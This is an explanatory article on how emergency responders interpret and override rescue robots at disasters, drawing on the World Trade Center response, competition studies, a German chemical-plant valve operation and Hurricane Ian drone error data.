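# How Emergency Responders Understand, Misread and Override Robots at Disaster Scenes

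## What does a responder need to know about a robot at a disaster scene?

Disaster robots are machines that emergency services send into places people cannot reach safely or in time. They may drive, walk, fly or search under water. Rescue teams have used them since the World Trade Center collapse in 2001, mostly to see and measure things from a distance. A responder is anyone working the emergency, including firefighters, medics, police officers, search specialists, plant crew and commanders. Few responders ever operate a robot, but many more rely on what it finds or have to share a corridor with it, so they need some idea of what it is doing.

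### The machines and their work

Many ground robots run on tracks. After a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, a shock-sensitive explosive gas remained in a damaged reactor. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues report in *Lessons from the Field* (2026) that their team sent in a compact tracked robot with an arm. The robot opened a valve to let inert gas into the reactor while people stayed about 200 metres away.

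Firefighting robots can be far heavier. The Los Angeles Fire Department's RS3 weighs 3,500 pounds and, according to Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous*, can spray water at ten times the rate of a conventional hose. The department's *Major Emergency Fire Erupts in Downtown LA* (2020) reports that on the robot's first job, its crew used it as a bulldozer to clear debris inside a burning commercial building. Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) reports that the department most values such machines for keeping crews out of conditions they might not survive. South Korean authorities had unmanned firefighting robots among some 60 pieces of equipment at a battery factory fire in August 2026, according to JOIFF's *Dangjin Lithium Battery Factory Fire Brought Under Control After Nearly 8 Hours* (2026).

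Legged robots are newer to disaster work. When a parking garage collapsed in Manhattan in April 2023, the New York fire department sent in drones and a robot dog with a thermal camera because the structure was too unstable for people. In the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of a press event, the fire commissioner conceded that the dog was built mainly for hazardous materials, not rubble piles. Heat also limits robots. The Chinese newspaper report *机器狗穿上航天“防火衣”，勇闯1000℃火海* (张, 2026) describes a remotely controlled robot dog in a heat-proof coat that walked about in a fire for ten minutes during a test with the Suzhou fire service. Most scout robots in Chinese service tolerate only about 300°C. *Nature-inspired 'vine robot' reaches where firefighters cannot after battery facility blaze* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that an inflatable "vine robot" inspected a burnt military battery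 store in South Korea, which held roughly 210,000 unexploded lithium batteries and which firefighters had been unable to enter for nearly two weeks.

Small drones cover more ground than any of these. Manzini, Murphy and Merrick (2023), in *Quantitative Data Analysis*, counted 281 flights on 44 missions by one multi-agency team after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. Of those flights, 223 were quick surveys of damage and need, and 47 were searches inside buildings or at their thresholds, where satellite positioning weakens and the pilot loses sight of the aircraft.

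*Search and Rescue Robotics*, a handbook chapter written around 2006 by Murphy, Tadokoro and colleagues, also lists moving rubble, shoring it up, carrying supplies, relaying radio signals and letting doctors talk to trapped people. Most deployments since then have used robots to look, though. The robot that opened the valve in Germany is unusual because it changed something at the scene.

### How much the robot does by itself

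The lowest level of control is teleoperation, in which the operator directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. The RS3's operator does this from up to 900 feet away while watching feeds from four cameras. At the next level, the operator marks waypoints on a map and the robot travels between them, as in pre-planned drone flights. During the Hurricane Ian response, pilots flew the first damage surveys by hand, using the view from the drone's camera. They switched largely to planned flights for mapping, then went back to flying by hand for the building searches.

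Under directed autonomy, a person sets priorities or assigns tasks, and the robots choose their own actions. An operator might assign a robot one floor to explore and leave the route to its software. Under full autonomy, nobody sets priorities or assigns tasks during the mission, but a supervisor may watch one or more robots and step in when needed. An override is an action that replaces or redirects what an autonomous robot was doing. Operators can also change the level of autonomy during a mission, as they did when conditions changed in a mock disaster mission that Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues ran for *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025).

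In practice, robots at disaster scenes operate near the bottom of this scale. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 responders in eight countries, most of whom thought that few of the robots now deployed could operate fully autonomously. The German case suggests one reason. The team removed a module with extra sensors and software to assist the operator because it needed Wi-Fi, which nobody could set up over that distance in time, and had no protection against a corrosive atmosphere. The operators then had to drive the robot manually and carefully, taking about ten minutes to cover a short distance to a reactor whose position they already knew.

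A person teleoperating a robot knows where it will go next because they are steering it. When the robot is more autonomous, its next move depends on software, and the operator has to find out what it will be. A firefighter standing next to the robot has to find this out at any level of autonomy.

### Who is on the scene

The operator directly controls or directs the robot; for a drone, this is the pilot. Operators seldom work alone. Robin Murphy, who has taken robots to more than 20 disasters, found that a drone near a damaged building needs three people: one to fly, one to look and one to act as safety officer, according to NSF's *Robots to the rescue*. Murphy and colleagues wrote in their chapter that ground robots then needed two or three people each, depending on type.

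Large operations add data managers. At Hurricane Ian, they organised and published the drone squads' data, and had to drive hard drives to universities and emergency operations centres because field connections were so poor. Outside experts also help. In the German plant, a member of the company's crisis team stood with the robot's operators and identified the right reactor and valve from the camera pictures.

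The incident commander has overall authority over the response and may never see the robot. Other responders near the robot have no screen and may not know who is driving it. Murphy and colleagues complained that research had concentrated on the operator and ignored people in front of the robot or beside it.

In the United States these people work within the Incident Command System, the standard structure of roles, reporting lines and planning cycles for an emergency response. Each person reports to one supervisor. *Lesson 2 Overview*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives five subordinates per supervisor as the optimal number, though incidents often break this guideline. A safety officer watches for hazards, and a planning section tracks the situation and every resource assigned to the incident. The work is divided into operational periods. According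 to FEMA's *Planning P*, in each period the commander reviews the objectives, the operations staff develop tactics, a meeting checks the plan, the commander approves it and supervisors brief their crews. Work assignments, requests for resources and progress reports must follow the chain of command, but any two people may share other information directly. So a firefighter may ask a robot's operator what the machine is doing, but a request to send it somewhere else has to go through the chain of command.

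### Status, intent and situation awareness

A robot's status is its current mode, position, health and communication link, and whether it is recording or stuck. Much of this is not visible from outside. In the Suzhou test, the remote terminal showed the battery at about 43°C and the joint motors at about 70°C, which nobody could have learned by watching the robot dog in the flames. During the Hurricane Ian response, a software fault tilted one drone's camera about 45 degrees away from straight down and made the images from two mapping missions unusable. An observer on the ground would have had little chance of noticing the tilt.

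Murphy and colleagues wanted an operator's display to combine the robot's camera view, its sensor and status readings and, if possible, a map showing the robot's location. The operators in Germany had a more limited display, with video from three cameras and a diagram of the robot's joints.

A robot's intent is what it will do next and the goal set by its program or orders. The term doesn't imply that the robot has a mind. Human crews get the equivalent in a briefing, which FEMA divides into the task, its purpose and how things should look when it is done. A robot's intent may exist only as a list of waypoints or a plan in the operator's head, and people working nearby may not have been told what it is.

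Situation awareness is the standard term for how well someone grasps a changing scene. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined three levels of it: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. For a responder watching a robot, these could be seeing that it has stopped, knowing why, and knowing whether it will start again. Information about the robot's status helps mainly with the first two levels, and the third requires some knowledge of its intent.

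Responders are also trying to understand the disaster itself, and the robot is only one of their sources. In the survey by Ruan and colleagues, 16 of the 22 responders named camera images as a way to do this, and equal numbers named talking to people on site and going to look in person.

### A robot stops in a stairwell

In a hypothetical case, a tracked robot is climbing the stairs of an apartment block after a gas explosion to look for casualties on the third floor. Its operator is in the street, and two firefighters are working one floor below the robot. The robot stops on a landing with its lights still on.

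| What may have happened | What it calls for | What a wrong reading costs |
|---|---|---|
| It is awaiting a command | The operator sends the next instruction | Everyone stands by for a robot that needs only a command, and the search stalls |
| It is replanning its route | Leave it alone for a short, fixed time | The operator takes over and discards a workable route, or a firefighter squeezes past as it moves off |
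| It is stuck on debris | Back it off slowly, using the cameras | More drive commands wedge it tighter or tip it down the stairs |
| It is out of radio contact | Restore the link and keep people clear | Someone goes up to fetch it, and it moves when the link returns |
| Its battery is low | Bring it back while there is charge | It runs flat on the landing and blocks a way out |
| It is broken | Send another robot or change the plan | The commander goes on counting on a report that will never come |

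Mistaking a working robot for a broken one is the worse error, because it can put a firefighter on the stairs beneath a heavy machine that is about to move. The opposite error wastes time, which can be serious when people are trapped. The sensible default for anyone nearby is therefore to assume that the robot can still move until the operator confirms otherwise.

A stop by itself is weak evidence that a robot has broken down. Murphy and colleagues cite studies in which ground robots inside collapsed buildings were moving only 51% of the time. They also report that, as of 2004, robots averaged about 20 hours between physical failures, which they translate as one failure every other shift. At three or four runs of about 20 minutes per shift, a robot would break down once every six to eight runs but stand still for about half of each run. Current robots may well fail less often, which would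 make a stop even weaker evidence of a breakdown.

Lost radio contact is harder to dismiss as a cause. At the World Trade Center, one robot sent back black frames for 1 minute 40 seconds of a seven-minute run before the link failed completely and its crew abandoned it. In Germany, the fire brigade gave up an indoor drone flight because the radio signal did not penetrate the building well enough. To the operator in the street, a frozen picture could mean a lost link, a flat battery or a breakdown. The firefighters below can see that the robot's lights are on, which makes a flat battery unlikely, but they cannot tell whether any command is getting through. A short radio exchange between them and the operator would rule out more causes than either could alone.

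They also need different information from that exchange. The operator has to find the cause. The firefighters need more to know whether the robot might move in the next few seconds, and in which direction. The incident commander needs neither answer but must know whether a report from the third floor is still coming, and roughly when.

### Where the evidence comes from

The most realistic evidence on how well people make such judgements comes from analyses of actual incidents. Manzini and colleagues could count every flight at Hurricane Ian and list the failures. But nobody controls the conditions at a disaster, and the record contains only what busy crews managed to keep. When one drone lost power over Fort Myers Beach, its data was lost and no one inspected the aircraft afterwards. Publication is also patchy. Murphy's centre, for example, flew at four other hurricanes without publishing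 an analysis. The people who write these reports have often run the robots themselves, as Lichtenfeld and colleagues did, and the New York City Mayor's Office was presenting equipment it wanted the public to accept.

Drills and mock-ups give researchers more control than real disasters do. In a mock disaster, Ruan and colleagues tested whether a summary of conditions around the robot helped its operator. They found that it lowered perceived workload and sped up switching between levels of autonomy. But training grounds are easier to work in than real disasters. Murphy and colleagues point out that the debris in many of them contains less metal than a real collapse, so radios and sensors perform better than they would at a disaster.

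Competitions put many robots through the same course, so their results are easy to compare. The best-known competition, RoboCup Rescue, uses a standard arena that has to be cheap and portable and does not reproduce the conditions human teams work in. Its scores are therefore more useful for understanding the robots than the people working around them.

In a simulator, researchers can present the same situation to every participant. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) used simulated missions to examine how expertise changes the way operators intervene. The usual weaknesses are the choice of participants and the low stakes. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tested radiation detection and search tasks with 16 students. None of them was in danger, and no casualty depended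 on their decisions.

Surveys reach working responders, but usually only a few. Ruan and colleagues recruited 22 responders through professional contacts, and most already liked robots. Questionnaires also record how well people think they can read a robot, which can differ greatly from how accurately they would read one on a dark staircase.

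## How do operators work out what their robot is doing, and how do they get it wrong?

An operator driving a robot inside a collapsed building usually cannot see it. They know which commands they sent, but they have to work out what the robot did from a camera picture, some sound and perhaps a few sensor readings. They also have to search the same picture for casualties. Operators first tried this at a real disaster in September 2001, with small robots on the rubble of the World Trade Center.

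### Small robots in the World Trade Center rubble

*Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that rescue teams called for the robots on eight shifts between 11 and 21 September and used them on four. The robots entered eight voids (gaps inside the rubble) to look for survivors and for quicker routes down to the basement, where people might still have been alive. A search camera on a pole could see about 2 metres into a void, while the robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres. The robots found no survivors but did find several sets of human remains.

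Most runs used one of two tracked robots the size of a shoebox, powered and controlled through a tether. Neither could sense its tilt, the distance it had travelled or the temperature around it. The operator watched through a camera close to the ground, which had a narrow view, and its picture gave no depth information. Robots often rolled over something or jammed against an obstacle just outside the frame. Most voids were full of paper, which the robots sank into, and something blocked the camera for an average of 18% of each run. The crew judged how far in the robot had gone by how much tether had disappeared into the hole.

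*Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response* (Casper and Murphy, 2003), the first study of people working with robots during a real rescue, reports 17 findings from data collected at the site. Researchers also used the videotapes to measure the operators' errors, which Murphy divides into mistakes, where the operator chooses the wrong action, and slips, where they choose the right action but carry it out badly.

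One mistake, adjusting the headlights, took up roughly 10% of the time in runs with the shoebox robots. Experienced operators kept doing it although they knew that the camera's automatic brightness correction largely cancelled the change. They told the researchers they were trying anything to get a better view.

The slips included an average of 0.25 collisions per run. For another 8.9% of the average run, the robot was stuck with its belly on rubble or in the wrong shape for the ground (one model could raise its front end to climb). Murphy attributes the slips to missing sensors and poor displays. That seems right for a robot stuck on its belly, since an operator who cannot see the rubble underneath lacks information rather than skill.

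All these figures come from the robots' own cameras. The police did not allow anyone to film the robots from outside, and the recordings of two early runs no longer exist. A scrape along a robot's side would barely show in footage from its own camera, so the collision figure may well be too low.

The most serious error was failing to recognize human remains in front of the robot. One picture from the rubble of Tower 2 shows three sets of remains: a torso, a head and a hand. Numerous members of the search task force viewed it repeatedly at the site but identified only the torso. Firefighters in Tampa noticed the other two when they reviewed the tape later, and other people then confirmed them. It is impossible to say how often searchers missed remains, because nobody knows what else was in the voids.

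Murphy concludes that human perception may not be good enough for this work without help, especially when people are physically and mentally tired. The picture is convincing evidence that people can miss victims' remains, but weak evidence that fatigue is the reason. The remains were badly burned, which made them hard for anyone to recognise, and the firefighters in Tampa probably had more time as well as more sleep.

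The operators were tired, but not from long spells at the controls. The average run lasted 6 minutes 44 seconds and the longest 24 minutes 40 seconds. On the night shift of 18 September, one crew searched for 13 minutes out of 12 hours and spent most of the rest waiting. Rescuers had walked away from the robots several times, so crews began keeping the robots switched on so that they could send a picture from inside the void within two minutes of a searcher's request. That left the operator very little time to get used to a dark, unfamiliar space.

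The tether also required a second person to handle it while the operator drove. The handler pulled it an average of 7.75 times per run to stop it from tangling and another 9.25 times to help the robot over obstacles or deeper into the rubble, which adds up to more than two pulls a minute. A sudden movement in the camera picture could therefore come from the robot's own driving or from a pull on the tether, and the operator might have to ask the handler which it was. Even the one wireless robot that crews used on the pile during those ten days had a safety rope. After the robot lost radio contact, the crew tried to pull it out by the rope, but the rope broke.

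### What operators said in the Miami drill

A drill in Miami two months later, in November 2001, suggested that the second person was useful for more than managing the tether. Five operators drove teleoperated robots during the 16-hour simulated disaster, and *Moonlight in Miami* (Burke, 2004) analysed what they said to the people around them. Their five runs produced 66 minutes of video and 272 coded operator statements, about one every 15 seconds. In 54% of those statements, the operators were building basic awareness of the situation.

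*Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Burke, Murphy and colleagues, describes a scheme for coding what people say during robot searches, developed from one for air traffic controllers. Researchers film the operator, record the robot's camera view and play the two side by side. Trained raters then label each statement with who spoke to whom, its topic, its grammatical form and its purpose. If an operator tells the tether handler, "I think we're up against a wall," a rater would record a comment from operator to tether handler, about the robot's position, that conveys uncertainty.

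What crew members talk about is the best indicator of their awareness. They are building or maintaining awareness when they talk about the robot's condition, position or surroundings, or connect something new with what they already knew. When they discuss which way to drive or where to search next, they are using the awareness they have. Raters can follow a crew from one kind of talk to the other without interrupting the search to ask questions. However, this method misses an operator who understands the scene but doesn't talk about it.

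In the Miami drill, operators with high awareness ratings talked to their teammates more about search strategy and about where the robot was and how it was placed. They also gave more instructions and reported more about the surroundings, the robot and the information they had gathered. Part of the difference was that these operators told their teammates things as well as asking them questions.

Burke found that operators turned to their teammates when they had trouble building or keeping awareness of the situation. Much of what they discussed was how the robot's view related to what they already knew, and much of the rest was how to plan the search. Firefighters who know collapsed buildings well have learnt to recognise them from standing height, so a room looks strange to them through a narrow lens a few inches above the floor. Burke argues that operators need a new mental model to make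 sense of this view, and that the search team needs a shared one to coordinate its work.

Five operators is a very small sample for a finding about differences between people. Dividing them into high and low groups leaves two or three in each at best, so one unusually talkative person could produce the whole contrast. The 272 statements do not solve this, because they all come from the same five people. With only five runs, it is also hard to separate an operator's ability from the difficulty of the place they searched. The drill is better evidence that operators struggled to understand the robot's view, and relied on other people to help, than it is for any exact percentage.

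Burke and colleagues report more support for this pattern in a later study of 28 robot operators. Operators with high awareness ratings performed better, and those who talked more with their teammates about the task's goals had higher ratings and found the victim more often. This still does not prove that talking caused the success, because a search that is going well gives people more to talk about, and a capable operator may have attention to spare for conversation.

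Burke and colleagues' summary of the 28-operator study does not support a much stronger claim that supporters of larger crews can also cite, that two people are nine times better than one at finding victims. The summary gives no such ratio. It compares operators who talked more with their teammates to operators who talked less, so it cannot show how any of them would have done alone. On this evidence, the nine-times figure is not a sound basis for deciding how many people to send.

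In one simulator experiment, eight people drove remote sensor vehicles alone and eight pairs did the same job. The pairs finished their missions sooner, even though they spent time talking, and rated the system as easier to use. Their advantage was in speed, however, and it required twice as many people. The stronger reason to use two people at an actual collapse is that someone has to mind the tether and the driver is often too busy steering to study the picture.

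### Watching operators and robots at the same time

At rescue competitions, researchers could film both the operator's screen and the robot, then compare what the operator saw with what had happened. They had lacked this outside view of the robot at the World Trade Center.

*Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue* (Scholtz, Young and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 semi-final and final runs by the top three teams at the 2003 RoboCup Rescue competition in Padua. One operator per team teleoperated its robots, which searched for dummies among overturned furniture, loose bricks and wire. The researchers defined a critical incident as any situation in which the robot could damage itself, a victim or its surroundings, and they coded only the incidents with bad outcomes. The table identifies each team by the main feature of its display.

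| What happened | Goggles and head-steered cameras | Camera pointing down at the robot | Map and 360-degree camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle trapped or hindered the robot | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| The robot bumped, slid or slipped while manoeuvring | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| The robot was unstable, tipped over or damaged | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The figures add up to 53 incidents, although the text of the paper gives 52. Either way, some of the best teams at the event had more than four incidents a run. The true number may be higher, because spotting an incident was harder than classifying it. The two people who coded the videos both found 71% of the incidents, and each found some that the other missed. Agreement about type was nearly perfect for the 22 incidents on which the researchers tested it.

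Scholtz and colleagues traced every incident to the operator's poor awareness of the robot's location, surroundings, activities or status, but their study left little room for any other result. Their scheme for classifying causes also covered people's awareness of each other, robots' awareness of each other and robots' awareness of people, but none of these could fail with a lone operator and robots that did not act for themselves. The only other cause in the scheme was confusion about the mission, which was unlikely because the mission was simple.

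Some of the incidents may also have had more to do with the robots themselves. The team with the camera pointing down at its robot had by far the least information on its display and the fewest incidents overall. Scholtz and colleagues note that its robot was unusually good at getting over rough ground, and such a robot can keep going even when its operator has misread the floor.

### Wrong beliefs about position and camera direction

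In *Rescuing Interfaces*, Yanco and Drury describe an operator who misread a camera at the 2002 robot rescue competition of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The robot drove for several minutes with its camera off-centre, and nothing on the display showed this. People tend to steer towards the middle of the picture. If the camera is pointing left, a gap that appears straight ahead is to the robot's left, and driving forward takes the robot into whatever is in front of it. The tilted drone camera at Hurricane Ian was a later case of the same problem, though it spoiled the images rather than the steering.

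For 2003, the team added indicators showing which way the camera was pointing. Its major penalties, which judges gave for errors such as collapsing part of the structure, fell from an average of 3.0 a run to 0.4. The indicators may have helped, but the team had also moved the video onto the main screen and finished its mapping software, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Minor penalties, for bumps and small damage, did not fall.

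An operator who is wrong about the robot's position may drive out of bounds or search the same area twice. Scholtz and colleagues saw several such errors in earlier rounds at Padua but none in the 12 runs they analysed. They point out that the arena was smaller than the standard one. Getting lost is likely to be a bigger problem in a large building with many similar rooms.

Robots can measure the distance they travel by counting the turns of their wheels or tracks, but in rubble the tracks slip and the count soon becomes useless. The crew of a robot in the damaged buildings around the World Trade Center periodically reset the counter and measured each distance from the last reset, so errors did not build up over the whole run.

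Slopes were difficult too. At Padua, operators had to judge a ramp's steepness from small visual cues in the video, with nothing of known size or angle for comparison. Some robots ended up on their sides or balanced on their back wheels.

### Contact the operator did not notice

When a robot gets stuck, the operator usually finds out indirectly. They command it to move, the picture stays the same, and perhaps they hear the motors racing, though the sound is useless at a noisy site. At Padua, operators who realized the robot was stuck often still did not know what was holding it.

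Operators have more trouble noticing contact when the robot can still move. Scholtz and colleagues saw robots pick up objects in their wheels or bodies and carry them along. This changed the robot's size and shape without the operator realizing it, and either the robot or the object could hit a wall or a victim. At the World Trade Center, a quarter-inch-thick piece of metal jammed in a gap half that width between one robot's track and its body. The camera faced forward, so the operator could not inspect the damage.

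Penalties at the AAAI competitions show that an operator can search well and still hit things often. In one run in 2002, the winning team found seven victims and collected 17 minor penalties. The judges did not record whether the operator noticed each bump, and some operators may have accepted a few to save time. That risk is reasonable around office furniture in a convention centre, but not under an unstable floor. Another team, which competed in all three years, improved its average only from 2.7 victims a run to 3.0, but its minor penalties fell from 2.0 to 0.2.

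The most direct remedy was to let the operator see the robot itself. The Padua operator who wore goggles could tilt a camera down to see the front wheels next to an obstacle, and drove the robot through some extremely tight gaps this way. At the 2004 AAAI competition, an operator whose robot was stuck went to the controls of another robot and drove it over to see what was holding the first robot and work out how to free it. Yanco and Drury recommend using one robot to view another whenever a team has more than one.

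### Mode errors

In a mode error, the operator acts as if the robot were in one operating mode when it is in another. This can happen when a robot sometimes follows the joystick exactly and sometimes doesn't. It could hardly have happened with the robots on the World Trade Center pile, which had no automatic driving modes, or with the teleoperated robots in the Padua analysis.

The robot that drove with its camera off-centre had several such modes, which the operator chose with buttons on a touch screen. In teleoperation mode, the operator did all the steering. In safe mode, they still steered, but the robot would not let them drive it into an obstacle. In shared mode, they indicated a direction and the robot found its own path that way. In autonomous mode, it drove itself.

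These differences could lead operators to misread the robot. An operator who forgets that the robot is in safe mode could push the joystick forward, see nothing happen and conclude that the robot is stuck or out of contact. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because an operator who believes that safe mode is on might drive straight at a wall, expecting the robot to stop. In shared mode, an operator who thinks they have full control could mistake the robot's detour around a chair for a steering fault and steer against it. These cases are hypothetical, but even a careful operator could make these mistakes, since the joystick looks and feels the same in every mode.

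The closest thing to a mode error at the World Trade Center was using a robot in the wrong shape for the ground. The videotape figures do not show whether operators had forgotten the robot's shape or knew it and chose badly. The operators who adjusted the headlights made a different kind of error. They knew the camera was correcting its own brightness but kept adjusting the lights anyway, so a clearer display of the camera's setting would probably not have stopped them.

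Most AAAI teams avoided the problem by teleoperating. The team with three years of entries relied a good deal on autonomy in 2002 and much less in the next two years, even though the 2002 version let its operator send one robot to a chosen point while giving orders to another. The rules gave teams no particular reason to prefer autonomy. Yanco and Drury suggest that driving may also have helped operators build their own mental picture of the arena, which is feasible in a run of 20 minutes or less. In their separate usability studies, people lost situation awareness after long periods of autonomy. An operator who takes over after such a period has to find out where the robot is and which mode it is in.

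### A valve in a German chemical plant

More than two decades after the World Trade Center response, the operators at the German chemical plant were still driving by camera. They had to turn the valve on the damaged reactor by at least 45 degrees. Turning it might set off a condensate sensitive to friction or shock. Dropping a tool or bumping the reactor could also cause an explosion, whereas a bump in a competition would have lost a team a quarter of a point.

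Lichtenfeld and colleagues describe how the team prepared for what the operators would struggle to see or judge. The team practised in another building on a similar valve at the same height, with the robot at a realistic distance. The robot could just reach the valve by raising itself on its flippers, but then it might tip over. The company's locksmith shop therefore made an extension for the arm, with a loop of metal rope at the end. The loop could pull the lever round even if the operators had slightly misjudged its position, whereas a rigid gripper would have needed an exact grasp and movement. The team marked the tip of the extension with yellow tape so that it would show up in poor light.

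On the day, the team relayed the robot's signal through two radio repeaters on nearby roofs. The operators steered around debris and metal hanging from the ceiling by the light of the robot's lamps and an extra torch on its arm. They had no map, depth measurement or collision warning. The plant employee who identified the reactor and valve for them had a similar role to the teammates in Miami, using knowledge of the place to interpret an unfamiliar picture. Lichtenfeld and colleagues write that this help shortened the time on site and contributed to the mission's success.

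The team had wanted an indoor drone to give the operators a second view of the arm and the valve, much as the competitor in 2004 had used one robot to look at another. After the fire brigade abandoned that flight, the operators had to do the most delicate part of the job with only the robot's cameras.

The operators could see on the video that the valve's lever had moved, but not whether gas was getting through, because a blocked pipe behind the open valve would have looked the same. The fire brigade sent a different drone to look at a flowmeter from outside the building, and its picture confirmed that the gas was flowing. This was a better check than another view of the valve because it did not depend on the robot or on the operators' reading of its cameras.

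Several of the problems from 2001 remained. The operators worked from flat pictures in bad light, could not easily judge distances, and needed another person to interpret what they saw. The radio link held, unlike the one in New York, but it still limited them to basic video and commands.

In both cases, useful software existed but was not on the robot. A year before the World Trade Center attack, researchers had demonstrated programs that drew an operator's attention to heat, movement and skin colour, but they could not easily move them to the robots available in New York. Lichtenfeld and colleagues had navigation and mapping aids, but these were on the sensor module that they had to remove. They believe that such aids would have made the approach faster and the hazards easier to see, but they could not test this during the mission.

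The German operators succeeded and did not report any misidentified valve or damaging collision. But this was one mission, and the team did not count bumps, wrong turns or hesitations as researchers had with the World Trade Center tapes, so its success does not establish that operators now misread their robots less often. A crew can still allow for misreadings in advance, as this one did, with a tool that works even when poorly aimed, a person who knows the building and a meter that the robot does not control.

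## How often does human error spoil robot missions at disasters?

Writers on disaster robots often repeat that human error causes about half of the robots' failures, a figure from Robin Murphy's 2014 book *Disaster Robotics*. According to Texas A&M University's *Robin R. Murphy's Disaster Robotics available February 2014* (2014), robots had rarely failed at disasters, but human error caused over 50% of the failures. Murphy's later paper on why operators make mistakes, *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, cites the book for the same figure.

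Human error could cause half of all failures and still spoil only a very small share of missions. The figure excludes missions that went well, so it doesn't measure how often human error spoils a mission.

### Half of how many failures?

The book covers 34 incidents between 2001 and 2013, according to Robohub's *New book on disaster robotics* (2014). Murphy told the magazine Emergency Management that the data from these incidents included 13 terminal failures, and that about 51% of the cases were human error. A terminal failure ends the mission without a result, rather than only delaying or degrading it as a non-terminal failure does.

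Thirteen failures cannot give a share of 51%, since seven would be 54% and six would be 46%. The smallest total that gives a share rounding to 51% is 35. The percentage may come from a larger set that includes non-terminal failures, but Murphy did not say so in the interview. If the total is 13, moving one failure from one cause to another changes each cause's share by almost eight percentage points.

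The list of disasters is uncertain too. CRASAR's *Soma Turkey Mine Disasters* (2014), a blog post from Murphy's Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, cites the same book for 28 disasters with robots in use or on site in those years, not 34. Murphy took part in 15 of the 34, so her own teams' experiences make up much of the record. She also warns in the book, as quoted in iRevolutions' *Rescue robotics introduction* (2015), that reporting is ad hoc and that there is "no guarantee that all deployments have been recorded". Some failures may therefore be missing, such as when an agency borrowed a robot, got it stuck and returned it without reporting the deployment.

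The "human" errors in the figure may include designers' mistakes as well as operators'. Murphy said in the interview that when she reviewed the errors, she found the designer at fault for not giving the user the information needed for a better decision. This is her judgement, and she did not say how many of the failures it covers. It agrees with her findings at the World Trade Center, where she blamed missing sensors and poor displays for many of the operators' slips. If she is right, the figure is a poor argument for replacing operators with software, because the software's designers may have caused many of the errors.

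Human error is hard to count partly because a failure can have several causes. The scheme Murphy uses to classify failures grew out of work with her student Jennifer Carlson, whose *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004) gathered 44 failures of ground robots from 13 studies and divided them into physical and human failures. Among the human failures, slips were more common than mistakes. But if an operator drives a robot into a hole that the camera could not show, whoever classifies the failure has to decide whether it was physical or human.

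### The first four days of Hurricane Ian

The response to Hurricane Ian in Florida in 2022 provides a much better denominator for an error rate, because data managers logged successful missions as well as failures. For *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, Murphy, Manzini and Peres searched the logs from the first four days of flying for signs of human error. Squads from fire, police, university and insurance organisations flew 34 drone missions over those days, all quick surveys of damage and need. The pilots used drones in their normal jobs, and every squad had trained for this kind of work or done it within the past year.

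Each morning, the squads received their assignments and slips of paper showing how to label the data. They returned in the late afternoon and gave their files to Murphy and Manzini, who served as the data managers. The two copied the files, checked them against the incident commander's requests and noted what was wrong. They counted a mission as a full success only if the right data arrived on time and in the right format.

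By that standard, only three of the 34 missions were free of human error. The squads completed another 27 with avoidable delays or poorer data, and failed to complete the other four. Murphy and colleagues counted 51 errors, five of them terminal. None of the 51 damaged a drone or endangered other aircraft.

The study separates procedural errors, such as ignoring an assignment or mislabelling data, from errors in handling the drone, such as choosing the wrong settings. The table shows when each kind occurred and whether the drone was flying a planned route by itself or was under manual control.

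| Phase of the mission | Procedural errors | Handling errors | Autonomous flight | Manual flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 0 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Flight | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| After the flight | 33 | 2 | 22 | 13 |
| Total | 35 | 16 | 26 | 25 |

Nearly all the procedural errors were misnamed files or folders, which have nothing to do with understanding a robot. Murphy and colleagues list 27 missions with such errors, although one mission appears twice. Renaming one batch took little time, but most squads handed in their data at the same hour, and the corrections made the data late for the incident commander's evening planning cycle.

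Lack of training doesn't seem to explain the misnamed files. The squads had practised the rules, the task force leader had gone over them again, and the format was on the slip of paper. Murphy and colleagues suspect that squads fell back on their own agencies' habits. They also suggest fatigue, because procedural errors rose from about 0.8 per mission on the first day to 1.4 on the last. But the work also changed over those four days, with more mapping and fewer manual inspections, so the rise is weak evidence for fatigue.

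Twenty missions included autonomous flight and 17 included manual flight, with three using both. Error rates were similar, at 1.3 per mission with autonomous flight and 1.5 with manual flight. Handling errors differed more, with four in autonomous flight and 12 in manual flight, but most of those 12 were the same omission. Squads had not set their drones to save a small extra file that makes it easier to document where a manual flight went. Because the difference comes mainly from that one setting, it is weak evidence on whether planned flights are easier to manage.

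A few errors concerned the mission itself. One squad surveyed an area nobody had asked for. Two squads without mapping training flew mapping missions by hand instead of using the software that guarantees complete coverage. One produced a poor map, and the other, which had not been asked for a map, produced data that could not be used to make one.

Fire squads made 22 errors, police squads made 22, and the university and insurance squads made seven. Murphy and colleagues do not say how many missions each group flew, so these totals cannot show which group was most careful.

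### The drone that was not recording

Only five of the 51 errors clearly involved a squad misjudging what its drone was doing or had done, but those five account for all four lost missions.

On one mission, the squad forgot to switch on data recording and flew the whole survey without it. They also failed to notice that there was no data at the final check after landing. The drone flew normally and its display didn't make the error obvious, so the only sign of this silent failure was the missing files.

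The final check is supposed to catch this, and the squads had learnt to do it in training. But Murphy and colleagues note that manufacturers' checklists focus on flight safety and often leave out data quality. Agencies may also skip the check in their everyday work. When a drone streams live video of a burning building to firefighters, a missing recording matters much less, so a crew used to such jobs could easily come to treat a safe landing as the end of the mission.

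The other three missions failed because the software bug tilted the camera after take-off. The drone followed the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were useless for mapping. These missions covered large areas that mattered greatly to incident command, and each failure caused a day's delay.

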